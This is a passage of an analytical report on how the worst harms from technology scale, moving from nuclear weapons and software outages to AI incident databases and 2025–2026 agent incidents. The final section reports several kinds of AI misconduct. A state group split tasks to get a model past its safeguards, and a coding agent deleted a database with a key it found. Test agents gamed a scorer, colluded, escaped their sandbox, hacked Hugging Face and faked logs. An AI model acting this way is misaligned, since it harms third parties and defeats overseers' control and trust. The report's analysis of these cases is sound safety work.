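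How much the atomic bomb increased the worst harm depends on what one counts. Teaching American History's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* gives 90,000 deaths for the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 and 80,000 immediate deaths for Hiroshima. The worst harm from one air raid therefore hardly changed, but it took only one bomb at Hiroshima, compared with nearly 300 bombers at Tokyo. Hiroshima was also not the first explosion equivalent to thousands of tons of TNT. The explosion of a munitions ship in Halifax, Canada, in 1917 is usually estimated at about 2,900 tons.

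The bombs weren't clearly cheaper for their explosive power either. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT in 1920. Both figures are rough, and the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb. The closest parallel in AI would be a system that lets a few people do what used to take an army. It would sharply increase the worst harm those people could cause, even if the worst a large government could do stayed the same.

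After Hiroshima, the record yield of a nuclear bomb doubled every nine months on average until 1952, then about every four years until 1961, when Tsar Bomba set the record that still stands. Physics did not prevent larger bombs. In 1954, Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, proposed one with a yield of 10 billion tons of TNT, 200 times that of Tsar Bomba.

Wellerstein explains why many planners thought very large nuclear bombs were pointless. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only as the cube root of the yield, so a bomb ten times as powerful reaches about 2.2 times as far and damages about 4.6 times the area. Ten of the smaller bombs would damage ten times the area and be easier to deliver. In 1963 a treaty also banned tests in the atmosphere. The worst harm a single bomb could cause levelled off, but the worst harm a war could cause kept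 growing because the nuclear powers built tens of thousands of smaller warheads.

This cap held because extra yield had little other use. Making an AI model more capable helps with nearly everything the model does, so developers have much stronger reasons to keep increasing capability.

The 1945 jump also had an unusual physical cause. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that nuclear reactions typically release about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and that almost no energy sources fall in between, so improving chemical explosives step by step could never have crossed that gap. Nobody has identified a similar gap in AI, though a system that gained control of existing weapons or industrial plants would also gain a large store of energy at once.

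Even with good physics, nuclear weapon designers sometimes misjudged how large an explosion could be. The World Economic Forum's *How today's nuclear weapons compare to those used in WWII* (2020) reports that the Castle Bravo test was expected to yield 5 megatons but yielded three times that. We have no comparable theory for calculating an AI model's capabilities in advance, so errors in predicting them could easily be larger.

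A bomb also does nothing until people decide where to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage, partly because its leaders chose not to try. An AI system that chose its own targets could act without a human decision.

### How often technologies jump

Nuclear weapons are a famous example, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures a jump by the number of years it was ahead of the old trend. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

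AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress, 39 of them to more than 100. Many were in trends so patchy that a jump was hard to tell from noise. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than 100 years, and these affected 12 of the 38 trends. About 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind.

Even these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and gives a rough guess that closer checking would confirm about four of them.

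Several jumps came when steady progress on one measure crossed a threshold on another. Aeroplanes gradually got faster and flew further, but their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. When one did in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A similar jump came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew, and Grace thinks people could have foreseen it. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to go extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone following rocket speeds could have estimated when one would have the range to do it.

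The chain model applies here too, with range as the missing step. This suggests that some jumps in harm from AI will be predictable, provided someone knows which ability is missing and measures it. For instance, in the replication tests described earlier, Claude models could break into a server long before they could reliably install a working model there.

For AI, the study found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress, either in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, won a major contest in 2012, or in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. But chess programs still went from losing to world champions to beating them easily over those years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from a low base rate for such jumps and finds the arguments that human-level AI will be an exception "uncompelling, but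 not decisively so".

Applying that base rate to AI is a problem because measuring jumps in years makes them look small in a fast-moving field. METR time horizons double every 129 days. If a new model's horizon were 2,300 times as long as its predecessor's, matching the leap from Grand Slam to Hiroshima, it would be only about four years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts wouldn't count it. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore weak evidence about how likely AI is to get a hundred or a thousand times more capable in one step.

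A jump may also be followed by further increases. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, it would be unwise to assume after the first sudden increase in harm from a technology that the harm will not grow further.

### Software that reaches many machines at once

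Software is a closer comparison to AI than explosives are, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost and networks carry it everywhere. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It infected perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris programmed it to disregard the result one time in seven, so copies piled up until machines became unusable. The US General Accounting Office cited loss estimates ranging from $100,000 to $10 million.

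In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. It spread through company networks by using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and put its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

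In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, when it sent its customers a faulty update. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

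The CrowdStrike outage, caused by a simple mistake, did about half as much damage as a state's cyberweapon and at least 540 times as much as the Morris worm. It hit about 1,400 times as many machines as the worm did. On the highest estimate, the worm cost $1,700 per machine, compared with about $640 for the outage. The outage figure is too low because it leaves out smaller companies and other countries, but the number of machines affected clearly explains most of the difference in total damage.

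Harm depends on more than reach. NotPetya permanently wiped data, which is worse than the crashes the CrowdStrike update caused, and it got its reach from its ability to spread between computers. But both first arrived through a trusted channel that delivered software to thousands of customers.

Updates to some AI models can also reach many organizations at once. If a hospital, a bank and an airline all depend on one model, a bad update could disrupt all three on the same morning, even if the model's abilities are limited. The worst harm the model could cause grows whenever another company connects it to an important system.

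The speed with which people contained earlier outbreaks may be a poor guide to how fast they could contain an AI agent, because the agent might adapt to their defenses. Within a day of the NotPetya attack, researchers found that a file with a certain name on a computer would stop the program from running there. NotPetya kept checking for that file and stopping when it found it. An AI agent in the same position might notice the file, delete it and carry on.

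### Stolen identities and nuclear accidents

Single disasters can't show how the worst case grows with scale, but a long list of events can. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008. For events involving more than about 70,000 people, the chance that a loss is at least V falls in proportion to

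1 / V^0.7

With an exponent of 0.7, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare. Up to 2006, the number of events soared while the distribution of losses stayed much the same. Ten times as many events should produce a largest loss about 27 times as big, even if the attackers don't improve. If AI lets many more people attempt attacks of this kind, the worst attack could therefore do much more harm even if each attempt is no better than before.

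Maillart and Sornette also compared losses with the size of the organisation, measured by number of employees. The largest losses grew as about the 1.3 power of size, so an organisation ten times as large had worst cases about 20 times as large. They suggest that big organisations may store more records per employee, attract more attackers, or have more outside connections that someone could exploit, but they didn't test which. They also infer that once attackers are inside, taking many records is hardly more work than taking a few.

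That fits the idea that the size of the target determines the damage. The study gives little support for applying the 1.3 directly to AI, because it measured employees rather than connected systems or the attacker's ability. The thieves were also people, who needed time to exploit each organisation they broke into. AI agents running in thousands of copies might not have that limit.

Nuclear power still had extreme accidents as its safety improved in other ways. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and put a dollar value on each, including $6 million per death. Serious accidents, those costing more than $20 million, became rarer per reactor. After about 1980 the typical one also became less costly, with the median falling from $283 million to $77 million. But the tail of the cost distribution got much heavier, and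 the 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

Their formula for the later period gives a serious accident about an 8% chance of costing more than $2 billion. For the earlier period, an exponential curve with the same median as the data gives about 0.5%. Someone who looked only at the typical accident would have concluded that nuclear power was getting safer in every way.

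Wheatley and colleagues ask whether better safety technology prevented small accidents but contributed to rare, extreme ones, a pattern other researchers have observed in complex systems. They also suggest that part of the change may come from reporting. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry may have started reporting more small events, which would lower the median without any change in safety. More reporting wouldn't explain Chernobyl or Fukushima, but a heavy tail is hard to measure precisely from so few disasters.

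AI safeguards could produce the same pattern if they stop most careless misuse but fail against a determined attacker. The number of AI incidents would then fall while the worst case got worse. A person using AI to cause harm would look for the weakest safeguard, and so might an AI system pursuing a harmful goal of its own. A reactor accident, by contrast, involves a known amount of fuel and isn't aimed at the weakest part of the containment building.

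## The largest documented harms involving AI

Wheatley and colleagues could study the tail of the distribution of nuclear accident costs because they had 174 accidents, each with a dollar value. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, so researchers rely on a few databases built mainly from news stories, and on the court cases and official inquiries that followed the worst disasters. For many of those disasters, people still disagree about how much the software contributed, or whether it was AI.

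### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near harm that people submit and editors review. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses language models to find AI incidents in news articles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. The monitor also held 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm.

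Much of the gap comes from how incidents are counted. The OECD's software groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it can count a story that returns to the news a week later as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

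A single entry in the AI Incident Database can stand for thousands of harms. The same search found two matching entries for 2024, with one harm each, and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that those 12 stood for between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, and one of them was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

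A harm appears in either database only if someone detects it, recognises AI as a cause, records it and reports it, and if the database picks up the report and the database's definition covers the event. A case with a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages would have a 53% chance of appearing. At 50% per stage, the chance would be under 2%. Mengesha and colleagues think that sudden, dramatic cases with English-speaking victims are the most likely to appear, and slow harms to poor or remote people the least likely. The databases should therefore cover the largest sudden disasters better than ordinary harms, but they could miss a very large harm that builds up over years.

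Yearly counts also depend on what editors had time for. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. They include a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton decided to search the local press there. Some of the 148 incidents happened in 2020 or 2021. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes correcting for such delays and using Google search data to separate real changes in risk from changes in public attention.

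The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of several kinds of harm in each entry in the AI Incident Database, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 of these incidents in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. For direct financial harm, 1,166 were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5.

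The severity ratings are not very reliable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models did at least as well, though the experts' score was low. The scale also stops at 5, so a loss a hundred times as large as one already rated 5 gets the same rating.

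*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on testing AI, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper treats the rise as a sign that companies deploy AI faster than anyone can check it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that incidents with moderate or high severity in several kinds of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, while the Stanford count rose by 56%. That would mean the share of incidents with such severity grew by up to about a quarter. This is only weak evidence that incidents got worse, because the experts agreed poorly and AI now gets much more attention in the press.

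Official reporting won't fill the gap soon. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents but doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and the most extreme events, and it doesn't require those reports to be made public either.

### Candidates for the worst case

The table lists the largest harms that people commonly blame on AI or automated decisions, with some smaller ones for comparison. The last column describes the software's role in each.

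| Date | Case | Documented harm | Part the software played |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | US "flash crash" | About $1 trillion of share value disappeared and mostly returned within an hour | Contributed; trading programs with fixed rules |
| August 2012 | Knight Capital | Trading loss of over $460 million in 45 minutes | Direct cause; ordinary software, not AI |
| 2005–2019 | Dutch childcare benefits | False fraud accusations against at least 26,000 parents | Contributed from 2013; a model that learned from past cases |
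| 2015–2019 | Australia's Robodebt | A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts, about 433,000 people | Direct cause; simple arithmetic, not AI |
| August 2017 onwards | Myanmar | At least 6,700 violent deaths in a month; over 700,000 refugees | Contributed by spreading hatred; size of effect unknown |
| October 2018, March 2019 | Boeing 737 MAX | 346 deaths in two crashes | Direct cause, with a faulty sensor; automation, arguably not AI |
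| 2018–2023 | Tesla Autopilot | At least 13 fatal crashes | Contributed, with inattentive drivers; AI |
| 2021 | Zillow's house purchases | Write-down of $304 million in one quarter | Contributed; AI price forecasts |
| From October 2023 | Israeli targeting in Gaza | Unknown number of deaths | Disputed; reportedly AI |
| January 2024 | Deepfake fraud at Arup | About $25 million | Criminals' tool; AI |
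| 2024–2026 | Chatbot-related deaths | Usually one death per case | Alleged; AI |
| February 2026 | Minab school strike | More than 150 deaths | Contributed, on officials' account; AI |

The 737 MAX has the highest death toll of any case in which software was clearly a direct cause. Its flight-control program pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights that crashed, the sensor was wrong, and the program kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Many engineers wouldn't call the program AI, because it followed a fixed rule and did no learning. But the AI Incident Database lists the crashes as its third incident, and an extract in Giudici and colleagues gives them a 4 out of 5 for direct physical harm. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the aftermath would cost it more than $18 billion, which also makes this the most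 expensive case in the table, excluding the flash crash's mostly temporary losses.

Robodebt was simpler still. The government divided a person's yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have to repay benefits from the months without work. Any clerk could have made this mistake, but automation let the government make it several hundred thousand times.

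The Dutch case did involve a machine-learning model, which scored benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud and used nationality as one indicator. Officials then demanded full repayment from families over small mistakes because they believed the law required it. A better model would have flagged fewer innocent families, but the repayment demands were ruinous because of the rules.

Myanmar may be the largest case by deaths, but nobody can say how much of the killing to attribute to AI. An estimated 6,700 people died in the month after the army began its attacks on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, according to one survey. UN investigators concluded that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, and Amnesty International later argued that its recommendation algorithms had promoted such posts. Soldiers acting on orders did most of the killing and might have done so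 without Facebook.

The harm from Israel's use of AI in Gaza is similarly hard to measure. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers knew it was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Palestinian health authorities have counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war, but there is no public record of which strikes were based on the system's output.

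The worst new case of 2026 in the databases is also a military one. On 28 February, at the start of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still classed it as a military site. Satellite images showed that the school had separate walls and entrances by 2017. Analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

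The evidence about AI's role comes from an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's account of it. Officials told Bloomberg that some military staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Palantir's Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. They also blamed a rushed schedule and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school, and that people kept the final decision. On this evidence, AI was one of several causes, and probably not the main one.

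The cases that involve chatbots are much smaller. Families have sued OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in the companies' chatbots, and Atherton's list includes an allegation that ChatGPT helped plan a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Few of these claims have gone through a trial. Fraud cases are more common but also mostly modest in scale. At the engineering firm Arup, an employee paid out about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used fake images of his colleagues. Atherton also lists a platform, reportedly with AI features, whose users in scam networks made $75 million, but nobody has shown how much of that was due to AI. There is no reliable worldwide total, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.

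Which incident ranks as the worst can depend on how one defines harm. Atherton's 148 incidents include the failure of Google's Android earthquake alerts in February 2023, when the system underestimated an earthquake in Turkey and didn't send urgent warnings to millions of people. More than 50,000 people died in Turkey. The harm from the failure is the deaths that a few seconds' warning would have prevented, and nobody knows how many there were. Counting all the deaths would make the failure by far the worst AI disaster on record.

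### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

Insurers care about how often AI fails and what each failure costs. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that, for the most advanced AI, incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to use, while the largest losses appear to be growing.

The first claim rests on two indexes, each set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series:

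- cases in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI
- lawsuits over such systems
- OpenAI's figures on harmful content
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and child abuse material.

The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models processed, and business spending. By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 and the usage index was 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

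Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with one or two series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions, so the result does not depend on a single odd series. The data have more serious problems, however. There are only three yearly figures, and several series have no data for 2023. The incident index mixes actual harms with attempts that companies blocked and unproven claims. Reporting may also have become less complete as AI became routine, although completeness would have had to drop about fivefold to account for the whole fall.

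The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's figures on harmful content rose 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the amount per message fell by only about 12%. OpenAI may have got better at finding violations, which would hide a larger improvement.

The second claim, about growing losses, rests on a few anecdotes. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company, was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results that allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect some of the lawsuits over deaths to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

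These cases weren't the largest losses of their years, so the trend they suggest depends on where one starts and what one includes. If one starts with the roughly C$812 that a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay, the worst loss appears to have grown more than ten-thousandfold in three years. But Zillow had already lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 while relying partly on AI to forecast house prices. Zillow's forecasts were a different kind of AI, which is a fair reason to leave them out of a study of chatbots and agents. The amounts in the lawsuits are also only claims, which can be far more than a court accepts.

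### Why records rise with use alone

Even if the claim about losses is right, it doesn't follow that AI has become more dangerous. Suppose damage has a heavy tail, so that the chance of an event causing at least x in damage is (m/x)^α. Here m is the smallest damage counted and α sets how quickly large events become rare. Among n independent events, the expected number that reach x is n(m/x)^α. The largest event will typically be about the size at which this number equals 1, which gives

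x = m × n^(1/α)

With α = 1.5, ten times as many events produce a record about 4.6 times as large, even if the systems are no more capable and the typical incident stays the same. The 27-fold increase described earlier for stolen personal data follows from the same formula with α = 0.7. Nobody has estimated α for AI incidents, and with so few large ones, any estimate would be very uncertain.

The n in the formula counts harmful events, so ten times the use gives ten times the events only if the rate of incidents per use stays the same. In the data from Trout and colleagues, the rate fell by 80%, but use grew 19-fold, so incidents still rose 3.8-fold. With α = 1.5, that increase alone would make the record about 2.4 times as large. To hold the record steady, developers would have had to cut the rate by about 95%.

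The Stanford counts allow a rougher test that works for any value of α. Suppose all 744 incidents from 2023 to 2025 came from the same distribution of damage. The largest would then have a 49% chance of occurring in 2025, because nearly half the incidents did. The chance that each year's worst incident was larger than the previous year's would be about 30%, so that pattern could easily arise without any change in the distribution.

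The formula assumes that events are independent, which may be less and less true of AI incidents. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could cause a single very large event. Wider use would then raise the record faster than the formula predicts.

### Capability or breadth of deployment

The harms documented so far don't fit Grey and Segerie's premise that more capable AI creates larger risks. Models have become far more capable since early 2023, yet no later case in the table has both a larger toll than the 737 MAX and a clear causal role for AI. The software that did the most damage most directly was very simple. Boeing's program could only move part of the tail, and Robodebt could do little more than divide a person's annual income by 26.

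The largest documented harms came from systems with low capability, a great deal of access and weak defences. One program could overrule a pilot, another could send debt notices to anyone on benefits, and Knight Capital's software could place millions of orders before anyone switched it off.

That is a good reason to worry about access, but it doesn't justify dismissing capability. Institutions have had decades to give simple software control over aircraft, markets and benefit payments, and most have been slower to give such control to language models. Because the comparison is between old systems with a lot of power and new ones with little, it can't show what a highly capable system would do with the same access.

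A fairer test compares one kind of AI with itself over time, as Mengesha and colleagues did for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged the person, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%, so growth in use more than accounts for the increase in harm, even though the models became more capable over the same period.

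The estimate depends heavily on OpenAI's own figures, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every company's chatbots. It also measures bad responses, most of which would not have led to a death. When they allowed for uncertainty, 59% of the weight went to falling harm per conversation and 10% to rising harm, while 32% could not be classified.

Deliberate misuse may be different. MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. Capability clearly mattered, because a cloned voice is useful to a scammer only if it is convincing. But once cloned voices were convincing, cheap and easy access could have produced most of the growth.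 News coverage also affects the counts. AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that it records many deepfake scams because the news covers them heavily. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for deepfake scams or cyberattacks, because attackers don't report how often they try.

The two explanations also overlap, because people use AI more when it can do more. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and military commanders credited AI with helping staff get through the intelligence quickly. Suppose 1% of targets are chosen by mistake, however fast the staff work. A process that selects 100 targets a day makes one mistake, and a faster one that selects 1,000 makes ten. AI can therefore raise the number of innocent people killed even if it is no worse than a person at judging any single target, and the worst of ten mistakes is likely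 to be worse than a single mistake.

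## Incidents with autonomous AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Most of the software in the cases above did what someone had set it up to do. AI agents can choose their own steps, and from late 2025 some of them broke into real computers or destroyed real data in the process. The incidents below all did far less damage than the 737 MAX or Robodebt, though some of the agents got much further than anyone had intended.

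### A spying campaign and a deleted database

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes worked for the Chinese state, had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. People in the group chose the targets, told Claude it was doing security tests for a legitimate company, and split the work into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of important decisions.

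The group got into only a few of the organisations. Claude's results sometimes included login details that didn't work, or public information presented as secret, so the spies had to check them. Anthropic also banned the accounts once it found them, which it couldn't have done if the group had used an equally good model that anyone can download.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its main database in April 2026. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had a problem with login details during a routine task and decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume, which held both the database and its backups. It used an access key it had found in an unrelated file, and the deletion took seconds.

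The founder, Jer Crane, first said that his newest usable backup was three months old, but the hosting company, Railway, later said it had restored the data. If Railway is right, the damage was mostly a few days of disruption. A company whose host kept no further copies could have lost its records permanently. The agent needed very little skill to delete the data, because the key it found let it delete everything without a person's confirmation.

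### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into it while trying to cheat on a test.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can attack software. An agent proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent was supposed to work in a sealed environment, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model, trained to be very persistent, did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

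Some tasks were impossible by mistake, so agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. They all had access to a shared service that supplied software packages, and they discovered they could use it to leave each other messages.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

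Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got it, so they started a large joint effort to fool the scorer. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on this check, so they could have just submitted the flags.

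About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part, even though agents recognised that it was outside their task. Karnofsky's takeover argument assumes that large numbers of AI systems would cooperate against people's wishes. These agents did so without being told to work together, though only to cheat on a test.

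The agents got in using login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, along with flaws in how the site processes uploaded data. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the site's data-processing workers, copied four private code repositories, and collected passwords for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds.

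### The delay before OpenAI noticed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The table gives the main dates from OpenAI's own report.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed some of the activity |
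| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the package service | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the break-in, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Got back online and attacked Hugging Face | None |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research cloud | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and made the link to Hugging Face |

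Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

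The agents had therefore been getting online without permission for 12 days in July, and OpenAI stopped them 55 days after they first did so in May. Despite this long delay, the total damage stayed small because the agents did so little damage each day.

The agents also got deep into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they obtained keys to the services that store the research system's passwords and control who can use it, and they opened connections that may have exposed part of the system to the internet. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Separately, agents replaced trusted software with a tampered version, but OpenAI found no sign that any other system had run it.

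Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents took control of a large part of OpenAI. But OpenAI's report describes control over research systems, and says that the incident did not affect customer data or products. Wijk and colleagues could not resolve this discrepancy, because their investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

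### What the attack cost

OpenAI used AI to search more than 7 billion log entries, and three experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for this was worth $4 million to $15 million. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, says Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face is demanding $100 million. The company's measured losses may be much lower, and even $100 million would be less than 2% of the estimated losses from the CrowdStrike outage.

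The harm to other people also seems to have been small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared related to the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company found no tampering with the public models its users download.

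The damage was probably limited mainly because the agents were looking for information about a scorer, and Hugging Face had little of it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

Good defence also helped. Hugging Face used AI to pick out the real warnings from its daily alerts and then reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Its first attempt at the reconstruction failed because the misuse safeguards in commercial AI models couldn't tell a victim from a hacker and blocked the models from handling the attackers' code. This slowed the defenders, while the attackers were running with fewer safeguards than usual. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines.

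The attack subsided partly through luck. A large share of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped running around the start of 12 July, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended at once.

The attack could have been much worse if it had spread to Hugging Face's users. On 13 July, agents altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the main code, but someone closed the proposal before the change was added. If agents had got harmful code into software that Hugging Face distributes, they might have reached thousands of other companies, as NotPetya did through an update to accounting software. The agents could also modify some of Hugging Face's computing systems, so a criminal with the same access might have shut down services and demanded a ransom.

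Better concealment would have given the agents more time. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents they studied had faked parts of the record of their own actions. The fakes they found were small tests, but they acknowledge that more sophisticated ones would have been harder to spot.

### Other agents that went outside their limits

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models had internet access by mistake during security tests. Hindustan Times describes them:

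- An early version of Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system and read a user's personal information, after it had tried to stop and failed.
- Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with a similar name. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
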